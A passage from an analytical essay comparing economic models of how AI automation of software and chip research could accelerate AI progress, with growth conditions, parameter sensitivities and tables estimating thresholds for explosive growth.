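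The last row of doubling times is also hard to believe for hardware. In that row, computation per dollar doubles in about four months, but making and packaging an ordinary chip takes about six. Each generation would be out of date before it left the factory, and AI companies would have good reason to postpone purchases. The model includes a one-year delay between research and commercial chips, but that delay stays the same however fast designs change.

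Davidson calculated each median separately, so the chip and software figures in a row may come from different runs. The table shows how fast each field improves, but not how much of that improvement came from AI's work in the field. Separating the loops would require running the model with automation switched off in one field at a time.

Davidson changed one parameter at a time and ranked them by their effect on how long AI takes to go from automating 20% of tasks to automating 100%. Returns to software research came fourth, behind the compute needed to train fully general AI, the gap between 20% and 100% automation, and the extent to which researchers duplicate each other's work. Returns to chip research were not among the seven parameters he listed. This suggests that software matters more than chips to the speed of the transition in this model, but the ranking also depends on how wide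 a range he gave each input, and software returns were the less certain of the two.

Besides training data and delays in using finished AI, the model leaves out the time people need to move from automated tasks to other work. If research staff took a year to retrain, partial automation would speed up both fields less than the model implies. In the model, AI ability also improves smoothly with research, and investors' spending grows faster after wake-up regardless of costs and returns.

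### GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) replaces the wake-up rule with the decisions of an imaginary planner. Each year, the planner divides the world's output among consumption, ordinary capital, and several kinds of AI investment to maximize total consumption over time. Epoch AI chose a planner partly to avoid guessing how the markets for chips and AI would work.

The planner can invest in AI by buying more compute, which includes chips, chip factories and data centres, or by paying for research on chips and software. Research in both fields has diminishing returns, following the idea production function. Training compute determines which tasks AI can do, and the compute for running AI determines how much work it does.

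GATE places more constraints on hardware than on software. Adding compute quickly costs more than adding it slowly, chips have a maximum efficiency that the user can set, and energy supply and waste heat can limit growth. A planner who wants much more effective compute within a year will therefore find new hardware expensive, while a better algorithm works on the chips already installed.

AI's help with research mostly reaches both fields through the economy. As AI takes over tasks, output grows, and the planner spends some of the extra output on research. A stripped-down version shows what this implies. Suppose AI does a share f of the economy's tasks in the Cobb-Douglas form, and that spending on research and chips grows in line with output. A 1% rise in AI labour then raises output by f%, software by f × r for software, and chips by f × r for chips. Growth feeds on itself if

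f × (1 + r for software + r for chips) > 1

With returns of 1 and 5, the threshold is one seventh, or 14% of tasks. This version leaves out bottlenecks and limits that are in GATE, so GATE would need more than 14% automation to keep accelerating. The calculation mainly shows that software and chip research are automated to the same degree if both buy their inputs from the general economy. A model like this therefore cannot represent a world where AI does 60% of software research and 10% of chip research.

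Epoch AI lists GATE's main outputs as economic growth, consumption, investment, the pace of automation, and the division of compute between training and running models. None of these separates progress due to better chips from progress due to better algorithms. Users could test the loops by lowering the returns to research in one field and comparing the results. The planner's split of research money would still be a poor forecast of actual spending, because a planner counts the benefits that companies' discoveries bring to everyone else. Epoch AI offers an optional setting in which the planner partly ignores those benefits and invests too little.

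GATE also has a single measure of software efficiency, which does not depend on the scale of training, so it cannot represent algorithms that help only in very large runs.

### The 2026 condition

In their 2026 model, Davidson and colleagues allow a different automation share in each field. The world economy has four sectors: the production of goods and services (Y), software research (S), chip research (H), and research on general technology for the rest of the economy (A). AI does a fixed share f of the tasks in each. Growth becomes explosive, meaning that its rate keeps rising, when

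fY + fS × rS + fH × rH + fA × rA/(1−α) > 1

The symbols rS, rH and rA are the returns to research in each field. The symbol α, roughly a third, is the share of output that depends on capital such as buildings and machines. The rest depends on labour.

Suppose an outside change, such as a one-off purchase of chips, raises AI labour by 1%. The condition follows from how much further AI labour rises once every sector has responded.

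1. In software research, input rises by fS%, because AI does a share fS of the tasks. Software efficiency eventually rises by fS × rS%.
2. In chip research, price-performance eventually rises by fH × rH% in the same way.
3. In general research, technology for the rest of the economy rises by fA × rA%, which raises output by the same percentage.
4. In production, AI does a share fY of the labour, and labour accounts for 1−α of output. Output rises by a further (1−α) × fY%.
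5. The economy invests part of the extra output in more capital, which produces still more output. The full gain is the sum from steps 3 and 4 divided by 1−α, which gives fY + fA × rA/(1−α).
6. Spending on AI chips rises in line with output.

AI labour is software efficiency multiplied by price-performance and by spending on chips, so the percentage increases from steps 1, 2 and 6 add up to the left side of the condition. If this sum is more than 1, the original 1% increase leads to a further increase of more than 1%, which leads to an even larger one, and growth keeps accelerating. The first and last terms are the economic loop, in which revenue from AI pays for more chips, and the middle two are the technological loop.

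If the sum, X, is below 1, each round of feedback adds less than the last, and an initial 1% rise in AI labour grows to 1/(1−X)% in total. Suppose AI does 30% of software research and 5% of chip research, with returns of 1 and 5 respectively, and nothing elsewhere. Then X is 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55, and the 1% rise grows to about 2.2%. Partial automation can therefore raise AI labour considerably without causing an explosion.

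### Thresholds and other values of r

The 2026 model uses values close to 1 for software and 5 for chips, which come from the historical record of each field. They give these thresholds:

| Where AI does the tasks | Share of tasks at which growth becomes explosive |
|---|---|
| Chip research only | 20% |
| Software research only | about 100% |
| Software and chip research equally | 17% |
| All four sectors equally | 13% |

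For chips alone, the condition is 5 × f > 1, so f must exceed 20%. For both research fields, it is 6 × f > 1. The figure for all sectors implies that general research adds little. With rA/(1−α) at about 0.5, the returns add up to 7.5, and chips account for 5 of that.

Suppose AI does 60% of the tasks in software research and 10% of those in chip research. Software contributes 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, and chips contribute 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The total of 1.1 is above the threshold of 1, which neither field would reach alone. If AI does 60% of software research, it needs to do only 8% of chip research to reach the threshold.

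The calculations below, which leave out the other two sectors, show that this result is sensitive to the returns. The lower values reflect the doubts raised earlier about each estimate: 3.5 accounts for equipment in chip research, 2.5 is based only on Intel's research, and 0.4 accounts for the compute that software experiments need.

| Returns to software | Returns to chips | Sum for 60% of software and 10% of chips | Threshold for chips alone | Threshold for both equally | Chip share needed if software is at 60% |
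|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.10 | 20% | 17% | 8% |
| 1 | 3.5 | 0.95 | 29% | 22% | 11% |
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.85 | 40% | 29% | 16% |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.15 | 40% | 25% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.80 | 20% | 18% | 14% |
| 0.4 | 3.5 | 0.59 | 29% | 26% | 22% |

The example crosses the threshold in two of the six rows. The plausible range of returns is too wide to tell from this condition alone whether a 60% share in software and a 10% share in chips would lead to explosive growth. If returns to software are well below 1, software research cannot produce explosive growth alone even when AI does all of it, but chip research still can at a fairly low share.

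The 0.4 in the last row is too pessimistic when both loops are running. It assumes that the number of chips for experiments stays fixed, whereas the hardware loop adds compute. The condition can include this directly. If experiment compute makes up two thirds of the input to software research, AI's thinking counts for only a third of software's returns, but each gain in chips also speeds up software:

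fS × rS/3 + fH × rH × (1 + 2rS/3) > 1

With returns of 1 and 5, the same example gives 0.2 from software and 0.83 from chips, for a total of 1.03. The total hardly changes, but chips now supply four fifths of it instead of less than half. Chip research alone would reach the threshold at 12% instead of 20%. This version assumes that companies use better chips to run more experiments, not just larger training runs.

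### The six-year simulation

Davidson and colleagues also simulated a case, calibrated to recent trends, in which AI does all of software research and 5% of the tasks in every other sector. The model reaches a singularity, where its growth rate becomes infinite, within six years. The sum in the condition is about 1.3, of which software contributes 1, chips 0.25, and the other two sectors the rest.

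Software research is exactly at the threshold here, so the other sectors decide the outcome. With λ = 1, the growth rate of software efficiency itself grows at a rate equal to

growth of research input − gS/rS

where gS is the growth rate of software efficiency. When AI does all of the research, input grows as fast as AI labour, which is gS plus the growth in physical compute. With rS = 1, the two gS terms cancel. Software progress therefore speeds up at exactly the rate at which physical compute grows.

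That rate is already high without any help from AI. Chips improve at a continuous rate of 37% a year, so even if spending stayed flat and AI did no chip research, the speed of software progress would double about every 1.9 years, rising from 110% a year to about 1,000% after six years. Growth would speed up very quickly but would not become infinite, because its speed would rise at a steady 37% a year.

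Automating 5% of chip research causes the singularity. AI labour initially grows about 147% a year from better software and chips, so its 5% share adds roughly 7 percentage points to the growth of chip research, about as much as the field's past growth of 7.4%. As software progress speeds up, this contribution increases, chips improve faster, and software progress accelerates further.

The simulation fully automates one field and automates very little of the others, so it models a strong software loop with a small push from hardware. It is not evidence that software research can explode alone, and it depends on chips improving at their usual pace in an industry where people still do 95% of the work.

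Limits on software improvement would also slow growth before the singularity. In the version where chips only keep their current pace, software would improve by about 10.6 orders of magnitude in six years, while Forethought's midpoint estimate of the total room for improvement is 12. Returns to software research would fall well below 1 long before software improved that much, and the sum in the condition would fall with them. The 2026 model holds returns constant and puts no limit on how far chips can improve, so its singularity date is best read as a sign of very fast growth for a few years.

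### Is chip research the stronger lever?

In the condition for growth to eventually accelerate, one more percentage point of automation in chip research counts five times as much as one in software research. This does not determine which loop adds more effective compute during the years of partial automation.

An equal amount of automation in both fields gives a fairer comparison over time. Suppose AI takes over 10% of the tasks in each, in the Cobb-Douglas form, and AI labour grows at a continuous rate of 150% a year, about what current progress in software and chips would provide. AI then adds 15 percentage points a year to the growth of research in each field. With λ = 1, research growing at its old rate n and an addition a, the gain over the old trend after t years is

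gain = [e^(−nt) × (1 + n × (e^((n+a)t) − 1)/(n+a))]^r

The table uses r = 1 and n = 110% for software, and r = 5 and n = 7.4% for chips. It leaves out the feedback from faster progress to AI labour and the one-off gain when people first move to other tasks.

| Years | Software | Chips, no delay | Chips, one-year delay | Chips, two-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.06 | 1.03 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
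| 3 | 1.38 | 1.30 | 1.12 | 1.03 |
| 5 | 1.86 | 2.12 | 1.61 | 1.30 |
| 8 | 2.92 | 6.80 | 4.37 | 2.96 |

The 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues has no delay between a discovery in chip research and new chips, which is the case most favourable to hardware. Software leads for about four years without a delay, six years with a one-year delay and eight years with a two-year delay.

In Davidson's 2023 simulations, AI takes a median of 4.3 years to go from 20% to 100% of research tasks. If partial automation lasts about that long, software research probably gives the larger gain for most or all of the period, even if software and chip research are equally automated. Chip research would give the larger gain over the whole period only if partial automation lasted much longer, as it does in the slowest tenth of his runs, which take 14.6 years or more. By then, the chip gain depends on the estimate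 of 5 remaining accurate far outside the historical record.

The condition also assumes that tasks substitute for each other easily. If they don't, η must replace each f in the condition, where η is the percentage by which research rises when AI labour rises by 1%. The resulting bottlenecks reduce AI's contribution most where it does few of the tasks, as is probably the case in chip research. With θ = 0.5 and ten times as much AI labour as human labour, η is about 0.18 in software at 60% automation and only 0.001 in chips at 10%. The sum falls from 1.1 to about 0.19, and chips contribute almost nothing to it.

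Under the same assumptions, automating chip research alone leads to explosive growth only when AI does 61% of the tasks, up from 20%. If software and chip research are automated equally, the threshold is 59%, up from 17%. More AI labour raises these thresholds further unless AI also takes over more tasks. The condition for explosive growth holds the shares fixed.

Automation still helps when research has bottlenecks. With θ = 0.5, AI doing 10% of chip research can raise research input by at most 23%. At r = 5, that would eventually make chips about 2.9 times as good as they would otherwise be. AI doing 10% of software research would make algorithms only 1.23 times as good, so chip research keeps its long-run advantage when AI does the same share of each. But AI doing 60% of software research could make algorithms up to 6.25 times as good, more than twice the gain from 10% of chip research,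 and most of that gain would arrive within a few years.

The comparison therefore depends on how far automation in chip research trails automation in software research. With returns of 1 for software and 5 for chips, chips contribute more to the original condition only if their automation share is more than a fifth of software's. If software's share were 26%, the proportion of research that Claude led at Anthropic in August 2026, chips would contribute equally at a share of about 5%. Nobody has measured the chip share, and the 2026 model doesn't predict it because it leaves out which tasks AI learns to do first. AI tools already do most of a few narrow jobs in chip design, but those jobs could add up to more or less than 5% of the field's work.

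## Models that treat chip progress as given

In most of the recent models of the software loop, AI cannot improve chips, so the models do not need an estimate of AI's share of chip research. Some modellers hold compute constant, so only software can improve. Others let compute grow along a path they choose in advance, which can include ordinary chip progress and rising budgets but not any extra chip progress that AI causes.

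Holding compute constant is a much stronger assumption than setting its path in advance. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year, and AI takes 4.3 years to go from 20% to 100% of research tasks in Davidson's median 2023 simulation. At that growth rate, a model with constant compute would leave out a 170-fold increase over those years. A model with a preset path would leave out only AI's contribution to chip research, which is small in the early years.

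Some of the earliest models instead included a feedback loop in chip progress. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes one that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In the model, AIs do the research that improves chips, so each doubling of computing speed makes them think twice as fast and halves the time to the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months, and computing speed becomes infinite after four years.

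Ord notes that this leaves out the growing amounts of labour and money that chip progress needs, and the minimum time it takes to produce a new generation. If a generation took at least a year, the third doubling would take a year instead of six months, and so would every doubling after it. The pace of chip progress would double and then stay constant.

### Constant compute

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson held hardware constant in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They were responding to sceptics who had argued that slow progress in chips would prevent an intelligence explosion, so they asked whether software could cause one on the chips that exist when AI takes over all AI research. They were also concerned that many proposals for governing AI track chips or regulate training runs above a certain size, and those measures would soon be outdated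 if AI improved quickly on the same hardware.

They estimated that the efficiency of language models doubled about every six months, a compromise between about eight months for training and about four months for the cost of running a model. They judged that efficiency was probably growing faster than the research effort behind it, which implies an r above 1 and accelerating progress. They concluded that a software explosion was plausible and could produce far more advanced AI within months. They noted that chips would in reality keep improving, which could make an explosion more likely.

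Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated the speed of such an explosion in a later paper for Forethought. Their simulation starts when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 AI copies that think 30 times as fast, a 900-fold increase in thinking. They assumed this would initially make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in recent years, with a median of 8.

The range draws partly on a survey of five AI researchers, who guessed that overall progress would become 2 to 20 times as fast, with a geometric mean of 5. Davidson and Houlden assumed that software had supplied half of recent progress, so with compute constant, software would have to improve ten times as fast to make overall progress five times as fast.

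After the initial jump, each doubling of software efficiency takes

2^(p × (1/r − 1))

times as long as the one before. Here r counts only the effect of extra thinking, and p measures how much an immediate increase in thinking speeds up research. At their median r of 1.2, and with p at 0.3 for example, each doubling takes about 3% less time than the last. Software would have to improve a millionfold before the pace doubled, and r would fall along the way as software approached its ceiling.

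| AI progress, measured at recent rates | Chance that it happens within one year | Chance that it happens within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

The one-year results are close to what the assumed initial speed-up would give by itself. For software alone to produce three years of overall progress in one year, it must improve six times as fast as usual, and for ten years of progress it must improve 20 times as fast. The initial speed-up is assumed to be between 2 and 32, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, which gives a 60% chance of at least 6 and a 17% chance of at least 20. The later acceleration matters more for the four-month results. Three years of progress in four months requires software to improve 18 times as fast as usual, and the initial range gives only a 21% chance of a speed-up that large.

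Leaving out AI's work on chips has little effect on the one-year figures, because a new design takes 12 to 15 months to go from tape-out to a running chip. Leaving out ordinary compute growth has a modest effect. If compute supplied half of past progress and kept growing at its usual rate, it would add half a year of progress, so a forecast of three years of progress in one year would become three and a half.

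Constant compute matters more to the question of whether progress fades. Suppose AI does all software research, thinking makes up a share α of research input, and compute grows at a rate gC. Better software adds AI labour, while more chips add both AI labour and experiments. Research input therefore grows at α × gS + gC, where gS is the growth rate of software efficiency. Steady progress requires gS to be r times that rate, so

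gS = gC × r / (1 − α × r)

Here r is the return to all research input, and the formula holds while α × r is below 1. With r = 1 and α = 1/3, software growth settles at 1.5 times compute growth. If compute stays constant, the loop fades out and software growth falls toward zero.

| Growth in compute | Software progress settles at |
|---|---|
| None | no growth |
| 1.49-fold a year (better chips, flat budgets) | 1.8-fold a year |
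| 2.2-fold a year (AI doubles the pace of chip progress, flat budgets) | 3.3-fold a year |
| 3.3-fold a year (recent trend) | 6-fold a year |

A software loop too weak to sustain itself on fixed chips can therefore still produce rapid progress as long as compute grows. In this version of the model, chip research has a large effect on software progress once budgets stop rising. Doubling the pace of chip progress then raises software progress from 1.8-fold to 3.3-fold a year.

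Chan and colleagues cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 and calculate that, if r stayed in that range after full automation and no other bottleneck emerged, the pace of AI progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half. AI-designed chips would arrive only near the end of that period, so including chip research would hardly change when the pace reached that level. Most of the uncertainty is about r, because correcting such estimates for a fixed supply of experiment compute brings them well below 1.

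### How long each round takes

Ord also holds compute constant, assuming it grows much more slowly than AI efficiency once AI is improving itself. That could be true during an explosion, but compute now grows about 3.3-fold a year, slightly faster than software efficiency, which grows about threefold.

Ord's main result is that AI can grow infinitely in finite time only if the time per round of the loop, which he calls the generation time, shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If each round took a fixed time, AI could improve by a larger and larger factor in every round without reaching infinity on any finite date. The generation time depends on what is being improved. AI can redesign its scaffold, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools, in seconds. A better pretraining method takes months, and a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique factories use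 to print the finest circuits, could take decades.

He thinks the rounds will more likely reach a minimum length. Progress would then speed up as AI replaced slower human work, settle at a fast exponential rate and eventually level off. This casts doubt on the singularity date in the 2026 network model by Davidson and colleagues, which has no delay between research and new chips, but growth could still be very fast before that date.

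Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, treats physical compute as a limit that AI cannot change. He borrows the idea of a reproduction number from the study of epidemics:

R = χ × a / σ

Here a is how strongly a gain in AI's research ability raises later research productivity, χ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, training and deployment, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. If R is above 1, each small improvement leads to a larger one in the next round. More compute or staff can speed up progress without changing R, so fast progress alone is not evidence of a self-sustaining loop.

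In Burtsev's scenarios, developers can use an AI system whose software is ready only once they have enough compute. He assumes that superintelligence needs 100 times as much compute as human-level general AI, and that compute grows at a continuous rate of 25% a year. In one scenario, software progress alone would take 11.8 years to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. If developers have twice the compute they need for human-level AI when its software is ready, they would wait about 15.6 years for enough compute for superintelligence.

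Burtsev presents these numbers as illustrations, not forecasts. But the assumed growth rate is slower than chip progress alone, which has been about 40% a year in continuous terms. At 40%, developers would have enough compute after 9.8 years, so software would again determine the date. The delay in this scenario comes entirely from the assumed growth rate, which AI-assisted chip research could change.

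Burtsev acknowledges that compute can also strengthen the loop itself, for example by shortening development cycles, but his scenarios leave this out.

### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, models the software loop in more detail. For its 2025 forecast, it estimated how long human researchers would need to get from one AI milestone to the next, then allowed for AI speeding them up. According to Forethought, this forecast was near the aggressive end of Davidson and Houlden's range. A rough calculation with Davidson and Houlden's model gives about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than the median *AI 2027* scenario.

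Users of the group's current model enter future levels of human staff and of compute for training, experiments and running AI. The model then calculates how quickly AI automates coding and, later, the judgement that researchers use to choose experiments. Better software makes AI more capable, but this does not change the compute levels that users entered. Those levels can include growing budgets and normal improvements in chips, which a constant-compute model leaves out.

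In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi reports that the group moved its forecast earlier after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. Thezvi disagrees with the group about when AI will be able to do all AI research, and puts the chance that this happens in 2027 somewhat below 50%. METR's evidence covers the pace of model improvement at one company, so it supports changing the software side of a forecast but not the assumptions about how AI affects chips.

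The missing hardware loop also matters less if full automation comes earlier. Engineers have to finish a chip design by about late 2026 for it to be running in data centres by the end of 2027. If AI could do all AI research by the end of 2027, its help with chip design that year would have contributed little of the compute behind that achievement. If full automation took until the mid-2030s, a compute forecast fixed today could leave out several generations of better chips.

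### A loop that is not yet strong enough

Cunningham and colleagues hold compute fixed in their main calculation, partly for simplicity and partly because they expect the larger economic feedback loops to be slower. They do write down a condition that includes those loops. Progress sustains its own acceleration if three effects add up to more than 1:

1. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and AI then finds better algorithms.
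2. More capable AI raises income, which pays for more training compute and data.
3. The extra income also pays for more experiments and more AI researchers.

The full condition depends on five more quantities, such as how much an improvement in AI raises output, and direct evidence on several of them is scarce. Cunningham and colleagues therefore estimate only the first effect. They list estimating the full condition and adding a hardware research sector as future work. In the economic loops, more money buys more compute, but AI does not make each chip better.

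Anthropic's staff survey, taken at face value, implied 9% more research effort per index point. Sustained acceleration requires 15%, so the loop's strength is about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is enough. If thinking accounts for only a third of research input, the strength falls to 0.2.

Holding compute fixed could also make this test too optimistic. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability is

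C = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms help only until A reaches T. After that, C equals T², so further software research adds nothing, while doubling compute makes AI four times as capable. Nobody thinks the real relationship is this stark. But the evidence that algorithms have improved faster at large scale suggests that a milder version may be true, and better chips would then be worth more than a software-only model implies.

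### Naam's estimate

In September 2026, the futurist and science-fiction author Ramez Naam argued in a guest post on the economics blog Noahpinion that the self-improvement loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He still expects AI to eventually do all AI research and to become superhuman in fields with easily checked answers, such as formal mathematics. But he doubts that this will lead to a runaway loop without a major conceptual breakthrough.

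Naam compares the loop's strength today, which he estimates at 0.1 to 0.2, with the strength it would need to sustain itself. The lower figure derived from Cunningham and colleagues' numbers is 0.2, the top of Naam's range, so the two calculations suggest a similar gap. They share some weaknesses, since neither uses a direct measurement of how much a better model adds to research.

Much of Naam's evidence concerns how little research AI can do alone. OpenAI reported that its models completed 86% of internal research tasks without help when the work would take a person less than 15 minutes. They succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, and that length was no greater in July than over the first seven months of 2026 as a whole. Benchmark results suggested that a model of that period should have the same success rate on tasks of about four hours, 16 times as long.

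Naam also argued that research has diminishing returns, that each advance takes more compute and money than the last, and that there was no visible acceleration, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* METR's assessment of Anthropic has since weakened the last argument, at least for that company. The Noahpinion article also cites an analysis by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who likewise found that each unit of AI progress has taken more resources than the last and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

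One objection is that whether a chart shows diminishing returns depends on its axes. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose ratings have risen in roughly a straight line. The rating is a logarithm of playing strength, so the same history looks exponential on a chart of the odds of beating a fixed opponent. AI capability has no agreed scale, so a chart of a benchmark index against spending can show falling or rising returns depending on whether the index is a logarithm of the quantity that matters.

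This objection is weaker when applied to estimates of the loop's overall strength. Cunningham and colleagues point out that rescaling capability changes both how much research each unit of capability adds and how many units an algorithm adds, but the changes cancel when the two are multiplied. An estimate that uses the same scale at both steps therefore doesn't depend on the choice of scale, but one that takes the steps from different benchmarks could.

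The axes also affect how large the gap in task length looks. A sixteenfold gap is four doublings, which would put OpenAI's models about 17 months behind the benchmark at METR's rate of one doubling every 131 days. But the flat results at OpenAI are a reason to doubt that the length of real research tasks models can complete is growing that fast.

In the network condition, the contributions of software and chip research add together, so chip research could make up for a weak software loop if it contributed enough to cover the shortfall. The table uses returns of 5 for chips and leaves out the economic loops.

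| Software loop's strength | Needed from chips | AI's share of chip research, tasks substitute easily | AI's share, with bottlenecks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (staff survey at face value) | 0.4 | 8% | 48% |
| 0.2 (thinking is a third of research; Naam's higher figure) | 0.8 | 16% | 58% |
| 0.1 (Naam's lower figure) | 0.9 | 18% | 60% |

The last column uses an elasticity of 0.5 and ten times as much AI labour as human labour. AI would then have to do about half or more of chip research, far beyond the narrow tasks it does now. The conditions in the more optimistic column could be met sooner, but the loop would still take years to speed up because each round has to wait for new chips. Naam's conclusion that the software loop is currently too weak could therefore be right, but it doesn't show that the two loops together will stay too weak.

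### How many years a model can leave out chip research

A software-only model misses the gain from chips. For the earlier example in which AI takes over 10% of the tasks in both fields, the table shows this gain as a share of AI's total contribution to effective compute, measured in doublings. The last column assumes that AI adds only a fifth as much to the growth of chip research as to that of software research.

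| Years | Equal automation, one-year chip delay | Equal automation, two-year delay | Chips get a fifth as much help, one-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 13% | 0% | 3% |
| 3 | 26% | 8% | 6% |
| 5 | 43% | 30% | 12% |
| 8 | 58% | 50% | 18% |

Leaving chip research out of a model looks safe over about two years. Over three to five years, it is reasonable only if AI helps chip research much less than software research or if hardware delays are long. Over eight years, a software-only model misses about half of AI's contribution if AI helps both fields equally. These figures exclude the extra software progress that better chips make possible, so the error could be somewhat larger over longer periods.

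The error from treating chip progress as given depends on the question as well as the number of years. Including AI-assisted chip research would barely change a forecast for 2027, or a forecast of AI progress in the first year after full automation, such as Davidson and Houlden's. It could change estimates of whether progress can keep accelerating, such as those by Cunningham and colleagues and by Naam, because these concern the long run, even though chip research adds almost nothing in the first two years.

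For forecasts of partial automation over several years, a realistic path for compute is a better starting point than constant compute. A modeller could then test the hardware loop by raising the growth rate of chip price-performance after a delay of one to two years.
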